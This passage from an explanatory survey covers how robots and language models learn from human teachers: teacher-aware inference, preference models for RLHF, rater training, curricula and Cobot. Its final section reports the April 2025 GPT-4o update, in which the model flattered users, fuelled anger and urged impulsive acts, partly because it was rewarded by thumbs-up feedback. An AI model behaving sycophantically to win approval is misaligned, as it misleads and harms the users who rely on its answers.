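0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A teacher-aware learner gives it a probability of 0, because a teacher who could have crossed the grass would have done so.

If the person was teaching, the literal learner has concluded too little, because it still gives a one-in-three chance to something she has ruled out. If she wasn't teaching and just preferred the pavement, the teacher-aware learner may have become certain of the wrong answer, and later evidence can't easily correct it. If she later walks across the lawn, a literal learner concludes that grass is fine, but a teacher-aware learner had given that event zero probability, so its formula can't produce an answer.

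Asked for a simple guess after the walk on the pavement, both learners would say that grass is off limits. The difference is in how sure they are. One way to measure this is the squared error, the square of the gap between 1 and the probability that the learner gives to the truth. Averaged over both possibilities and every route the person might take, the errors are:

| | Literal learner | Teacher-aware learner |
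|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal teacher | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 comes from the cases where grass is fine (half the time) but a literal teacher takes the pavement anyway (half of those), because the teacher-aware learner is then completely wrong.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

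1. pedagogic teacher and teacher-aware learner
2. pedagogic teacher and literal learner
3. literal teacher and literal learner
4. literal teacher and teacher-aware learner

The proof compares each adjacent pair in the list. The teacher-aware learner is by definition the best response to the pedagogic teacher, so no other learner does better with her. The pedagogic teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal learner as the literal teacher does. The literal learner is the best response to the literal teacher, so a teacher-aware learner can't do better with that teacher.

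A mismatch therefore does more harm when the learner wrongly assumes it is being taught than when it fails to recognise teaching. The proof requires only that people's attempts to teach leave a literal learner no worse off.

But it compares pairs with different people in them, and a designer can choose only the learner. The last step is the useful part for her, because it guarantees that the literal learner's worst result is no worse than the teacher-aware learner's worst. How much weight she should give the worst case depends on how many people teach. If a share p of people teach in the grass example, the teacher-aware learner's average error is (1 − p) × 0.25 and the literal learner's is p × 0.056 + (1 − p) × 0.167. The two are equal at p = 0.6, so a designer who is confident that more than 60% of her users will teach should choose the teacher-aware learner.

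### What happened with real demonstrations

To test this on people, Milli and Dragan reused the paths that the 60 workers had produced on the coloured tiles. They took their model of a pedagogic teacher from a follow-up by Ho and colleagues and kept the settings that had best matched people's paths. In this model, the teacher earns the points on the tiles, plus a bonus for every step that raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. Each learner then used a path to infer the most probable of the eight reward functions.

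As the proof predicts, the teacher-aware learner was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the teacher-aware learner when both learned from people who were teaching. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that teacher-awareness does harm when people teach. But the teacher-aware learner had no detectable advantage with these people, even though its model was fitted to their demonstrations.

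When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the teacher-aware learner outperformed the literal one. The method itself therefore works, and the problem must come from how real teachers differ from the model.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach were not really teaching, so they checked which model described each person better. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. With about 30 people in the teaching group, the true share could be anywhere from roughly half to 85%, so it is unclear whether even the 60% in the grass example is a safe assumption. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the teacher-aware learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal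 learner's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles, choosing each move pedagogically with some probability and literally otherwise. The best single probability for the whole group was 0.5, and the teacher-aware learner still reached 97% accuracy with simulated people who all used that value. But the best values for individuals tended to cluster towards the purely literal and purely pedagogical ends, and when the simulated people used those values, accuracy was again 90%.

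Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result. In the simulations, a teacher-aware learner with 90% accuracy would still outperform the literal one, so people must depart from the model in other ways too. The swerving paths in the first experiment are one example, though from a different task.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

When Milli and Dragan gave the teacher-aware learner the mixed model of the teacher, which predicted people's moves far better, the learner's accuracy didn't improve. They also give a small example in which better predictions make a learner worse at working out the reward.

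A learner has to tell two reward functions, A and B, apart from three kinds of path. It has nine examples:

| True reward function | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model of the teacher gives the three paths probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 under A, and 0, 1/3 and 2/3 under B. These match the examples exactly. A second model gives the same probabilities under A but wrongly swaps the last two under B, giving 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

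The nine paths together have probability (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ under the accurate model and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ under the inaccurate one, so they are four times as probable under the accurate model. But only path 2 matters for inferring the reward function, since path 1 always means A and path 3 always means B. Starting from even odds, the accurate model gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each after path 2, so it assigns the right answers in all three ambiguous cases a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. The inaccurate model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. Since one of the three cases is A and two are B, it assigns the right answers a probability of (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

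(Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which appears to be a slip. It would bring the score down to 8/81, about 0.099, and the example would then prove the opposite of what they want.)

The inaccurate model does better here because its mistake offsets another one, which is that the learner starts from even odds although B is twice as common as A in the examples. If the learner started from the right odds, the accurate model would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and the inaccurate one 16/125, or 0.128. So the example is not a reason to prefer bad models. But any real model of a teacher contains several mistakes, and correcting one can worsen the effect of another. A model can also earn a high score for predicting behaviour that is uninformative about the reward, such as how often people wander when all the nearby tiles are safe.

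Milli and Dragan suggest that one could instead fit the model directly to how well it infers rewards, though the calculation is harder. They also suggest helping people become better teachers, perhaps by giving them simpler learners to teach.

### The case for expecting a teacher

Anca Dragan, who wrote this warning with Milli, also worked on the three papers that argue most directly for robots that expect people to teach them. These papers are based on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the game to correct two flaws they see in learning from ordinary demonstrations. First, a robot that watches someone get her morning coffee could learn to want coffee itself, when it should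 want her to have coffee. Second, she teaches the robot poorly if she just makes the coffee efficiently, because it doesn't see where she keeps the spare beans or what to do when something goes wrong.

An example about office supplies proves the second point. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot initially knows nothing about θ.

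Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she likes staples better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas an expert working alone would do so only if she had no preference.

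This proves that people have a reason to teach, but not that the robot needs to know they are teaching. A literal robot takes one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, while a teacher-aware robot takes it to mean that θ is somewhere around 0.5. Both then make 50 of each, so all of the gain comes from the teacher. The gain also came from the teacher in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations. On a grid with several rewarding areas, an expert went straight to the best one and stayed there, while an instructive demonstrator visited more than one. Across 500 random reward functions, a standard learner learned more from the instructive routes, even though it assumed it was watching an expert.

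*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that expects to be taught with a literal one. In its example, a person wants soup, but her robot helper thinks she wants salad. At one point she waits. The literal robot learns too little from this and carries on with the salad. The robot that expects teaching switches to soup after the same pause, because it reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to confirm it.

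With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the teacher-aware pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored what the robot knew. The gain shrinks as people become less reliable, and at β = 1 the success rates were 29% and 24%.

These figures compare the best pair in Milli and Dragan's ranking with the third, so the two papers don't contradict each other. In both, the best pair is a person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught. The comparison leaves out a robot that expects to be taught by someone who isn't teaching. This could happen in a real kitchen, where a person may stop adding ingredients because the phone rang.

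A person and a robot can also coordinate in more than one way. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Swapping the buttons' meanings would work just as well, as long as both sides knew. A robot that had settled on the wrong convention would misread every press, however carefully the person chose it. People usually find the obvious convention without discussing it, and Fisac and colleagues think robots will need some way to do so too.

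*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) covers the missing case. Its main contribution is a much faster way of solving these games, which made it possible to study more complicated kitchens. In the solutions, a person who wants a sandwich may wait for one turn, because any ingredient she could add would also go into the soup. When simulated people taught in this way, the robot made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if the people were noisy. When they didn't teach, it succeeded about 70% of the time with perfectly rational people and about 40% with noisy ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that it is very important for people to teach. But the robots appear to have expected teaching in every case, so a designer who can't count on people to teach may conclude instead that the robot shouldn't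 expect it. Testing a literal robot with the same people would have been a useful comparison.

Almost all the evidence in favour comes from simulated people who follow the model. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they call "very preliminary". It gave some encouraging signs that people teach through their actions when they work with a robot, and that a robot can make better use of this teaching if it expects it.

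*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* later simulated a robot arm that had to recognise which of 35 block arrangements a teacher was demonstrating and then produce it. With 100 demonstrations per arrangement, the "pragmatic" learner recognised 61% of the goals of a teacher who made no effort to be clear, compared with 31% for the literal learner. With a pedagogic teacher, the rates were 69% and 50%, so the pragmatic learner did better with both teachers. But this learner only practises recognising its own goals, so it can't be wrong about the teacher in the way that Milli and Dragan describe, and the simulation doesn't settle whether a learner should assume it is being taught. It does suggest that some of the benefits people hope to get from teacher-awareness may be available more safely by other means. The pragmatic learner's practice matters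 most when demonstrations are scarce. With 1,000 per arrangement, the two learners were about equally good at recognising the goals of the teacher who made no effort to be clear.

### Why the arrows gave a different answer

People taught better with arrows when the learner assumed it was being taught, but this assumption had no detectable benefit when people demonstrated on coloured tiles. Both groups knew they were supposed to teach. Several differences between the studies could explain the results, and no experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

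The learner in the arrow study could work out what each rejected arrow would have taught it, but a person on the tiles could have taken any of a huge number of paths, including loops of any length. Ho and colleagues' first model of showing included only paths up to a fixed length, which was at most 11 steps in the best fits, though some people took more than 25 steps. What a person didn't do is weak evidence if the learner is wrong about her options.

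The students could also see a map of what the learner had concluded. They had the map when teaching both kinds of learner, so it can't by itself explain why one did better. It may have mattered in combination with the teacher-aware learner's stronger inferences from each choice. If the learner wrongly lowered its estimate of a tile, the student could notice and pick an arrow in a later round to correct it. In the coloured-tile study, each person gave her demonstration without any feedback from the learner, so she couldn't correct an unjustified conclusion. She also thought she was teaching another person, whom she may have expected to infer more than she showed.

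Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, directly tested how much people gain from knowing what the learner already knows. In their study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate by building pairs of arrangements, one better and one worse. They took turns with a simulated second teacher behind a screen, so they didn't know what the robot had learned in the meantime. In one condition, the robot gave them no information. In another, it showed them a pair of arrangements summarising its current belief. In a third, it worked out what they probably still believed about it and showed them the pair that would best correct their belief.

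The correcting pairs led to a better final result than silence or the summaries, but the gains were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from people's own turns, the correcting pairs still did better than silence but not better than the summaries. The students' complete map gave them much more information than one pair of arrangements, so its effect could be larger. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot models the teacher's beliefs to help her choose, but it does not use that model to infer more from her choice.

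The settings are harder to compare. Milli and Dragan's teacher-aware learner used values chosen to predict people's paths, not to recover rewards from them. Matching people's paths should still have favoured this learner, but it didn't perform best. The arrow study doesn't report its β. If its researchers chose the value that gave the best teaching results, their learner was tuned to recover rewards, unlike Milli and Dragan's.

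Finally, the studies measured success differently. The arrow study recorded how far 25 numbers were from their true values, along with the behaviour they produced, so small improvements in many of the numbers could add up to a clear advantage. On the tiles, a learner scored only if its best guess out of eight was right. In the grass example, the learners would score the same on that measure with either kind of teacher, although their squared errors differ in both cases. Milli and Dragan's measure could therefore have missed a benefit of teacher-awareness, if it made the learner more confident in correct answers. It could also have missed some of the harm, because a wrong guess counted the same however confident the learner was.

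The two studies also used literal learners of different strength. On the tiles, the literal learner used Bayesian inference over all eight reward functions, so it extracted all the information it could from a path, given its assumptions about the person. With the arrows, it took only one small step per choice, which left a teacher-aware learner more room to improve on it. Repeating the arrow study with a Bayesian literal learner, and hiding the map from half of the students, would show how much of the advantage came from understanding the teacher.

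## Choosing the better of two clips: changing the teacher instead of the learner

Another way to deal with a poor model of the teacher is to change the teacher to fit the model. Milli and Dragan's suggestion of helping people teach better points to this approach, and researchers have tried it with people who choose the better of two clips.

### From choices to rewards

The usual learner predicts the choice between clips A and B with the Bradley-Terry model:

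P(she prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β = 1. A clip's score is normally the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the *partial return*. If the rewards add up to 3 in clip A and 1 in clip B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time.

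The learner has to estimate these totals from the teacher's choices. It starts with a guess at the reward function, calculates how probable that guess makes each of her choices, and adjusts the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose she sees the same two clips ten times and picks A seven times. Her choices are most probable if A's total is higher by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The learner can estimate this gap because her choices are inconsistent. If she had picked A every time, a larger gap would always fit better, and her choices would show only that A is better.

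Without that inconsistency, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives a reward of -10, so the gamble is worth taking only if winning gives more than 10. A teacher who compares totals without error ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether winning gives 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell from her rankings whether to gamble.

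Even if the teacher makes random errors, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. If every clip lasts three steps, adding 2 per step raises every total by 6 and leaves the differences unchanged. A robot that should lose 1 per step could therefore learn that it gains 1 per step, and would then avoid the goal to keep collecting reward. Including pairs in which one clip ends early fixes this, because the extra 2 per step then changes the two totals by different amounts. Knox and colleagues collected additional comparisons solely to help the partial-return learner, which without them did worse than an agent moving at random.

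### Judging totals or judging decisions

Knox and colleagues doubted that people compare total rewards at all. Suppose a robot is in a corridor, four steps to the left of a green tile. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the green tile gives +10 and ends the task. A coin two steps to the robot's left cancels the penalty for stepping onto its tile. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the green tile, and the other shows it taking two steps away and landing on the coin.

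| | Towards the green tile | Away, onto the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Best total from the starting tile | 6 | 6 |
| Best total after making these moves | −2 + 8 = 6 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

*Regret* measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When moves have predictable results, regret is the best total the robot could have achieved from the start minus the best total it can still achieve after the moves in the clip. To predict a choice, Knox and colleagues use the negative of each clip's regret as its score in the formula.

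The two accounts predict different choices here. If people compare totals, they should choose the walk to the coin 73% of the time, but if they compare regret, they should choose the walk towards the green tile 95% of the time. Most readers would probably also choose the walk towards the green tile.

A learner that wrongly assumes the teacher compares total reward has to explain her choice by the tiles the robot crossed, so it may infer that the coin is bad or that the tiles near the green one are rewarding in themselves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion between how good a move is and how much reward it earns. Regret is closely related to the advantage that COACH uses, but regret compares a move with the best one available, while COACH's advantage compares it with what the learner usually does.

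To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. The workers first learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

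The average loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual choices a higher probability, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret described the choices better than partial return did, but it left most of what people did unexplained. Better evidence against partial return comes from pairs with the same difference in total reward. Even among these, people tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

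The choice of model affected how much feedback the learner needed. When Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into small sets of roughly 18 to 90, the learner that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than the other learner. With sets of about 180 or more, both learners always drove near-optimally.

A weakness of regret is that it assumes people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The researchers deliberately made this hard on their grid, and regret still did better. But a novice watching a surgical robot may not know the best move. Regret also does not count luck, so someone who follows it strictly will prefer a clip of a person sensibly refusing a lottery ticket to one of a person buying a ticket and winning. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface could influence which they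 choose.

### Teaching people to compare differently

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this idea with the same delivery van. After everyone had learned the rewards, the researchers tried to get some people to compare totals and others to compare regret, and left a control group alone.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched those each rule would produce if applied without error. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the people the researchers had pushed towards that rule.

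| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices matching total reward | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity with each clip | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained them, then changed the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

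One group saw each clip's score and another saw its "opportunity cost", a friendlier name for regret. Displaying these numbers had a large effect, although nobody told participants to use them. But computing the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The pairs of clips also differed between participants, which may explain some of the effect. The training and rewording experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs.

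Training is possible in practice. Participants learned to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". The second ranks clips from the same starting point exactly as regret does. They then practised on pairs from other maps, with feedback on whether they had chosen correctly. The instructions also warned them against using the other rule. For example, people learning to compare scores so far were told not to pick a path because the van looked likely to do well later. When participants judged the real clips, the question named the quantity they had learned.

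Both kinds of training made people follow the intended rule more closely, but only regret training led to better reward functions in this experiment. People trained to compare totals taught the learner relatively poorly, even though it assumed that they compared totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity described above, in which different reward functions fit the same totals-based choices. A teacher can therefore choose the way the learner assumes and still not give it the information it needs.

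In real use, people would have to apply their training to a task whose rewards the trainer doesn't know. The third experiment came closer to this by training people on the van and then having them judge clips of a spaceship with different rewards. The habit of comparing totals carried over, but the habit of comparing regret didn't increase, probably because regret is tiring to calculate. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on regret rated their difficulty in focusing at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on totals, and they were less confident that they could calculate the quantity they had been taught. They also had less room to improve, because the control group already followed regret in 73% of its choices. Surprisingly, both kinds of training led to better reward functions in the new game, so how well a rule matches people's choices doesn't fully predict how useful those choices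 are.

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people's choices follow total reward somewhat more closely, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no detectable difference to how closely they followed regret.

In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the effect of a question was hard to predict. There, the researchers could distinguish regret, which judges the decision, from a third rule that judges how well things turned out, including where the van ended up. They wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage the third rule. But by one of their measures, it moved people significantly towards regret, and neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction.

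Apart from the display experiment, these results come from very few people. The significance tests count each choice separately, but only nine or ten people made the roughly 430 to 500 choices in each group. In the rewording experiment, two or three people with unusual habits could have produced much of the 10-point difference. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people from that experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment, for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. If more than half of the volunteers can't give usable answers about a simple grid, explaining the task may matter more than choosing the best question.

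Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these rules largely disappear when each clip contains only one decision, as in most training of language models. The choice of rule therefore matters more for tasks with many steps than for a single chatbot answer.

### Does training distort what people want to say?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. But people trained to compare totals often disagreed with that rule. They rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while people trained on regret rated their agreement with their own rule at 6.3. The first group still followed its rule in about three quarters of its choices, so some of those choices probably went against what people would otherwise have said.

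This needn't mislead the learner, as long as it interprets the teacher's choice by the same rule she used to make it. In the corridor, a teacher trained to compare totals picks the walk to the coin, even if she thinks it is a silly thing for the robot to do. A learner designed to interpret choices as comparisons of totals then correctly infers that the coin is worth something. If the teacher followed her own judgment instead, the same learner would draw a false conclusion about the tiles.

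The defence works only if she can calculate the quantity, which the participants could do because they had been given a price list. A person teaching a household robot has no such list. She may dislike how close the robot comes to the cat without being able to put a number on each step. If training encourages her to add up only the things that are easy to count, her answers may no longer reflect that dislike. The learner would then know less about what she wants, even though her choices would fit its model better.

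The experiments couldn't detect this loss because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success against a reward function they had written themselves, and removed participants who seemed not to understand it. To test the objection, the researchers would need to have people teach a goal of their own, with and without training, and then ask them which of the resulting robots they would rather keep.

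Answers from untrained people don't purely reflect their values either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want the system to learn certain norms. The wording of any question, including "Which path do you prefer?", also steers people toward some interpretation.

The objection is therefore strongest against training people in a rule they don't believe in. Teaching regret requires less of a change, since control groups in the last three rows of the table followed it in 69% to 73% of their choices without instruction, but that also leaves less to gain from teaching it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgment. A learner could then learn from one set that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from the other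 that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Lessons that novices design

Teachers can also influence learning by choosing what the learner practises, and they may need less correction when they do. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) returned to the virtual dog that carries objects around a small house. This time, people designed a *curriculum*, a sequence of easier tasks to prepare the dog for the command "move the bag to the yellow room", and a simulated trainer gave the feedback.

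Participants chose the tasks for their curriculum from 94 combinations of a command and a house layout, which didn't include the final task. They watched the simulated trainer teach the dog their curriculum, then had to revise it at least once. Peng and colleagues kept 80 of the 95 Mechanical Turk workers, excluding those who finished in under five minutes or submitted only one-task curricula. This gave them 160 curricula, a first and a last from each person, with an average length of 3.4 tasks.

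After these lessons, the dog needed less feedback to learn the final task than without them. This was true whether the simulated trainer was always right, gave wrong feedback 20% of the time, or responded only when the dog was uncertain. But the dog also needed feedback during the lessons. With that included, the lessons reduced the total feedback, compared with teaching the final task directly, only when the trainer was always right.

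People's curricula reduced the feedback needed on the final task more than random curricula did, but they required more feedback in total. Length could partly explain both results. The random curricula averaged 2.5 tasks, and the longer ones always made the final task easier to learn.

What people chose to teach is more convincing evidence of skill. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of random curricula. Curricula that focused on these concepts also required less feedback, both on the final task and overall. People often started with a very simple house containing one important concept, and also included complicated houses that resembled the final one. Reversing the order of the houses on the screen did not significantly change which ones they picked.

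Peng and colleagues then changed the dog's learning algorithm to use this habit. Before the final task, the algorithm counted which concepts had appeared most often in the dog's lessons and gave goals involving those concepts a higher probability. The dog then needed significantly less feedback with all three simulated trainers. Modelling a teaching habit can therefore reduce the feedback a learner needs, at least when people have an obvious reason for the habit. However, Peng and colleagues tested the new algorithm on the same curricula in which they had found the habit, so the gain might be smaller with other teachers or a different house.

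### Ratings and groups of clips

A better interface may also get more information from people without asking them to change how they judge. For example, people could rate clips one at a time, which would let them say that two clips are both bad. The eight raters in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* could choose how many rating levels to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some used a level for only one clip.

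The learner handles this by using the order of the levels rather than the distances between them, so the person doesn't have to see the steps between levels as equally large. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and penalises any difference from the person's order. Suppose she put three clips at levels 1, 2 and 0, but the learner ranks them 0, 2 and 1. Its error is the average of the squared differences, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

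Each person gave 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots. Agents trained on the resulting rewards learned faster and performed better than those trained with an older method that sorts predicted totals into fixed ranges. People rated their overall workload at only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they didn't compare pairs of clips, so the study can't show that rating is easier than comparing. Eight people are also too few to show how much people in general differ in how they use a scale.

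*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) kept comparisons but let people make many at once. The program arranges clips of a robot in a circular tree, with similar movements on neighbouring branches. The user selects two groups, removes clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to what she wants. The tree shows which groups she has already compared and suggests which to compare next, but she can ignore the suggestions.

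In simulations on six robot tasks, this approach raised the final reward by 69% over ordinary pairwise comparison. In an evaluation with experts, it produced 86.7% more preferences. That number doesn't measure how much more information the learner gained, because preferences from the same group judgment are not independent. If a user puts one clumsy movement in a group of good ones without noticing, that mistake can affect several preferences.

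The experts' results also don't show whether novices could use the tree. It gives people much more control than two clips and a button, but they have to understand how the program has grouped the movements and decide which comparisons are worth making. Participants in the curriculum study managed a similar choice among 94 tasks, but they had plain-English commands to guide them. Someone using the tree has to work out what the movements in each branch have in common.

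## Reward buttons in public use: Cobot and ChatGPT

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recruited the teachers and told them what to teach. People who use a public system have their own aims and may not think of themselves as teachers. Cobot, a chat agent from 2000, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, both learned from such people.

### A chat agent in a virtual living room

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world, laid out as a mansion, whose users type commands to talk and act. In 1999, researchers at AT&T Labs put a program called Cobot in its Living Room, where five to twenty people were usually present. Cobot answered questions, especially about who interacted with whom, and became very popular. From May 2000 it also acted unprompted, and anyone could reward or punish it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) reports on the first five months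 of this period.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in) in one of two ways, comment on the social state of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users responded with the commands "reward" and "punish". Cobot also counted gestures that people already used with each other, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker feedback. It applied all feedback to its most recent unprompted action.

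Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was present. Isbell and colleagues expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training, and didn't want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else. Only 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 unprompted actions (5%) received any feedback, and as they expected, a few users gave much of it. Of the 254 users who responded, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so 50 times or more. One of those 15, "User M", responded 594 times.

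For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to choosing at random, because they had given it too little feedback or had no strong preferences. For User M, it chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% at random. For User S, who had responded only 69 times, it chose social comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% at random. When either of them was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's favourites. It also learned some preferences that depended on the situation. For example, one user seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been a lot of them.

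Cobot clearly responded to its feedback, but that feedback may not always have expressed what people thought of its unprompted actions. Users sometimes rewarded Cobot for answering a question, and the reward then went to its last unprompted action. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) also describes users competing for a high place on the list of people who interacted with Cobot most. Someone who hugged Cobot to climb that list would have unintentionally rewarded its last unprompted action.

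The average reward fell over the five months, although a learner should normally earn more as it improves. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons: people in LambdaMOO value novelty and may have become bored, and satisfied people stop giving feedback. Users M and S fit the second explanation, since they responded less often even as Cobot learned what they liked. But like the workers who trained the dog in the house, they may just have been tired. A second Cobot that never learned would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

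Cobot's effect on the community is even harder to establish. Some users complained that Cobot filled the room with unwanted text, and some female characters said it had attracted more young men. Isbell and colleagues point out that it is difficult to separate Cobot's influence from other factors, or even to know whether more young men came.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

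*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, published on May 2, describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as one of several possible causes. OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals. The update combined changes to how it used feedback, memory and recent data, among others, and one of these changes added a reward signal based on the buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The button data had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

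Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives honest criticism of a business plan 0.8 and flattery 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs 0.2, criticism scores 0.72 and flattery 0.58, so training favours criticism. If both weights are 0.5, criticism scores 0.60 and flattery 0.70, so training favours flattery, even though both signals score the answers as before. Anything else that weakened the main signal would have a similar effect.

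OpenAI published no such weights. To find out how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy, it would have to train two versions of the update that differed only in the thumbs signal and compare how sycophantic they were. Neither post reports this comparison, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Thumbs data probably contributed, but we can't say how much, or whether the update would have been acceptable without it.

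OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to earn. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

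Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even subtle changes. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its release. In its first post, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

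### What a thumb records, and who gives one

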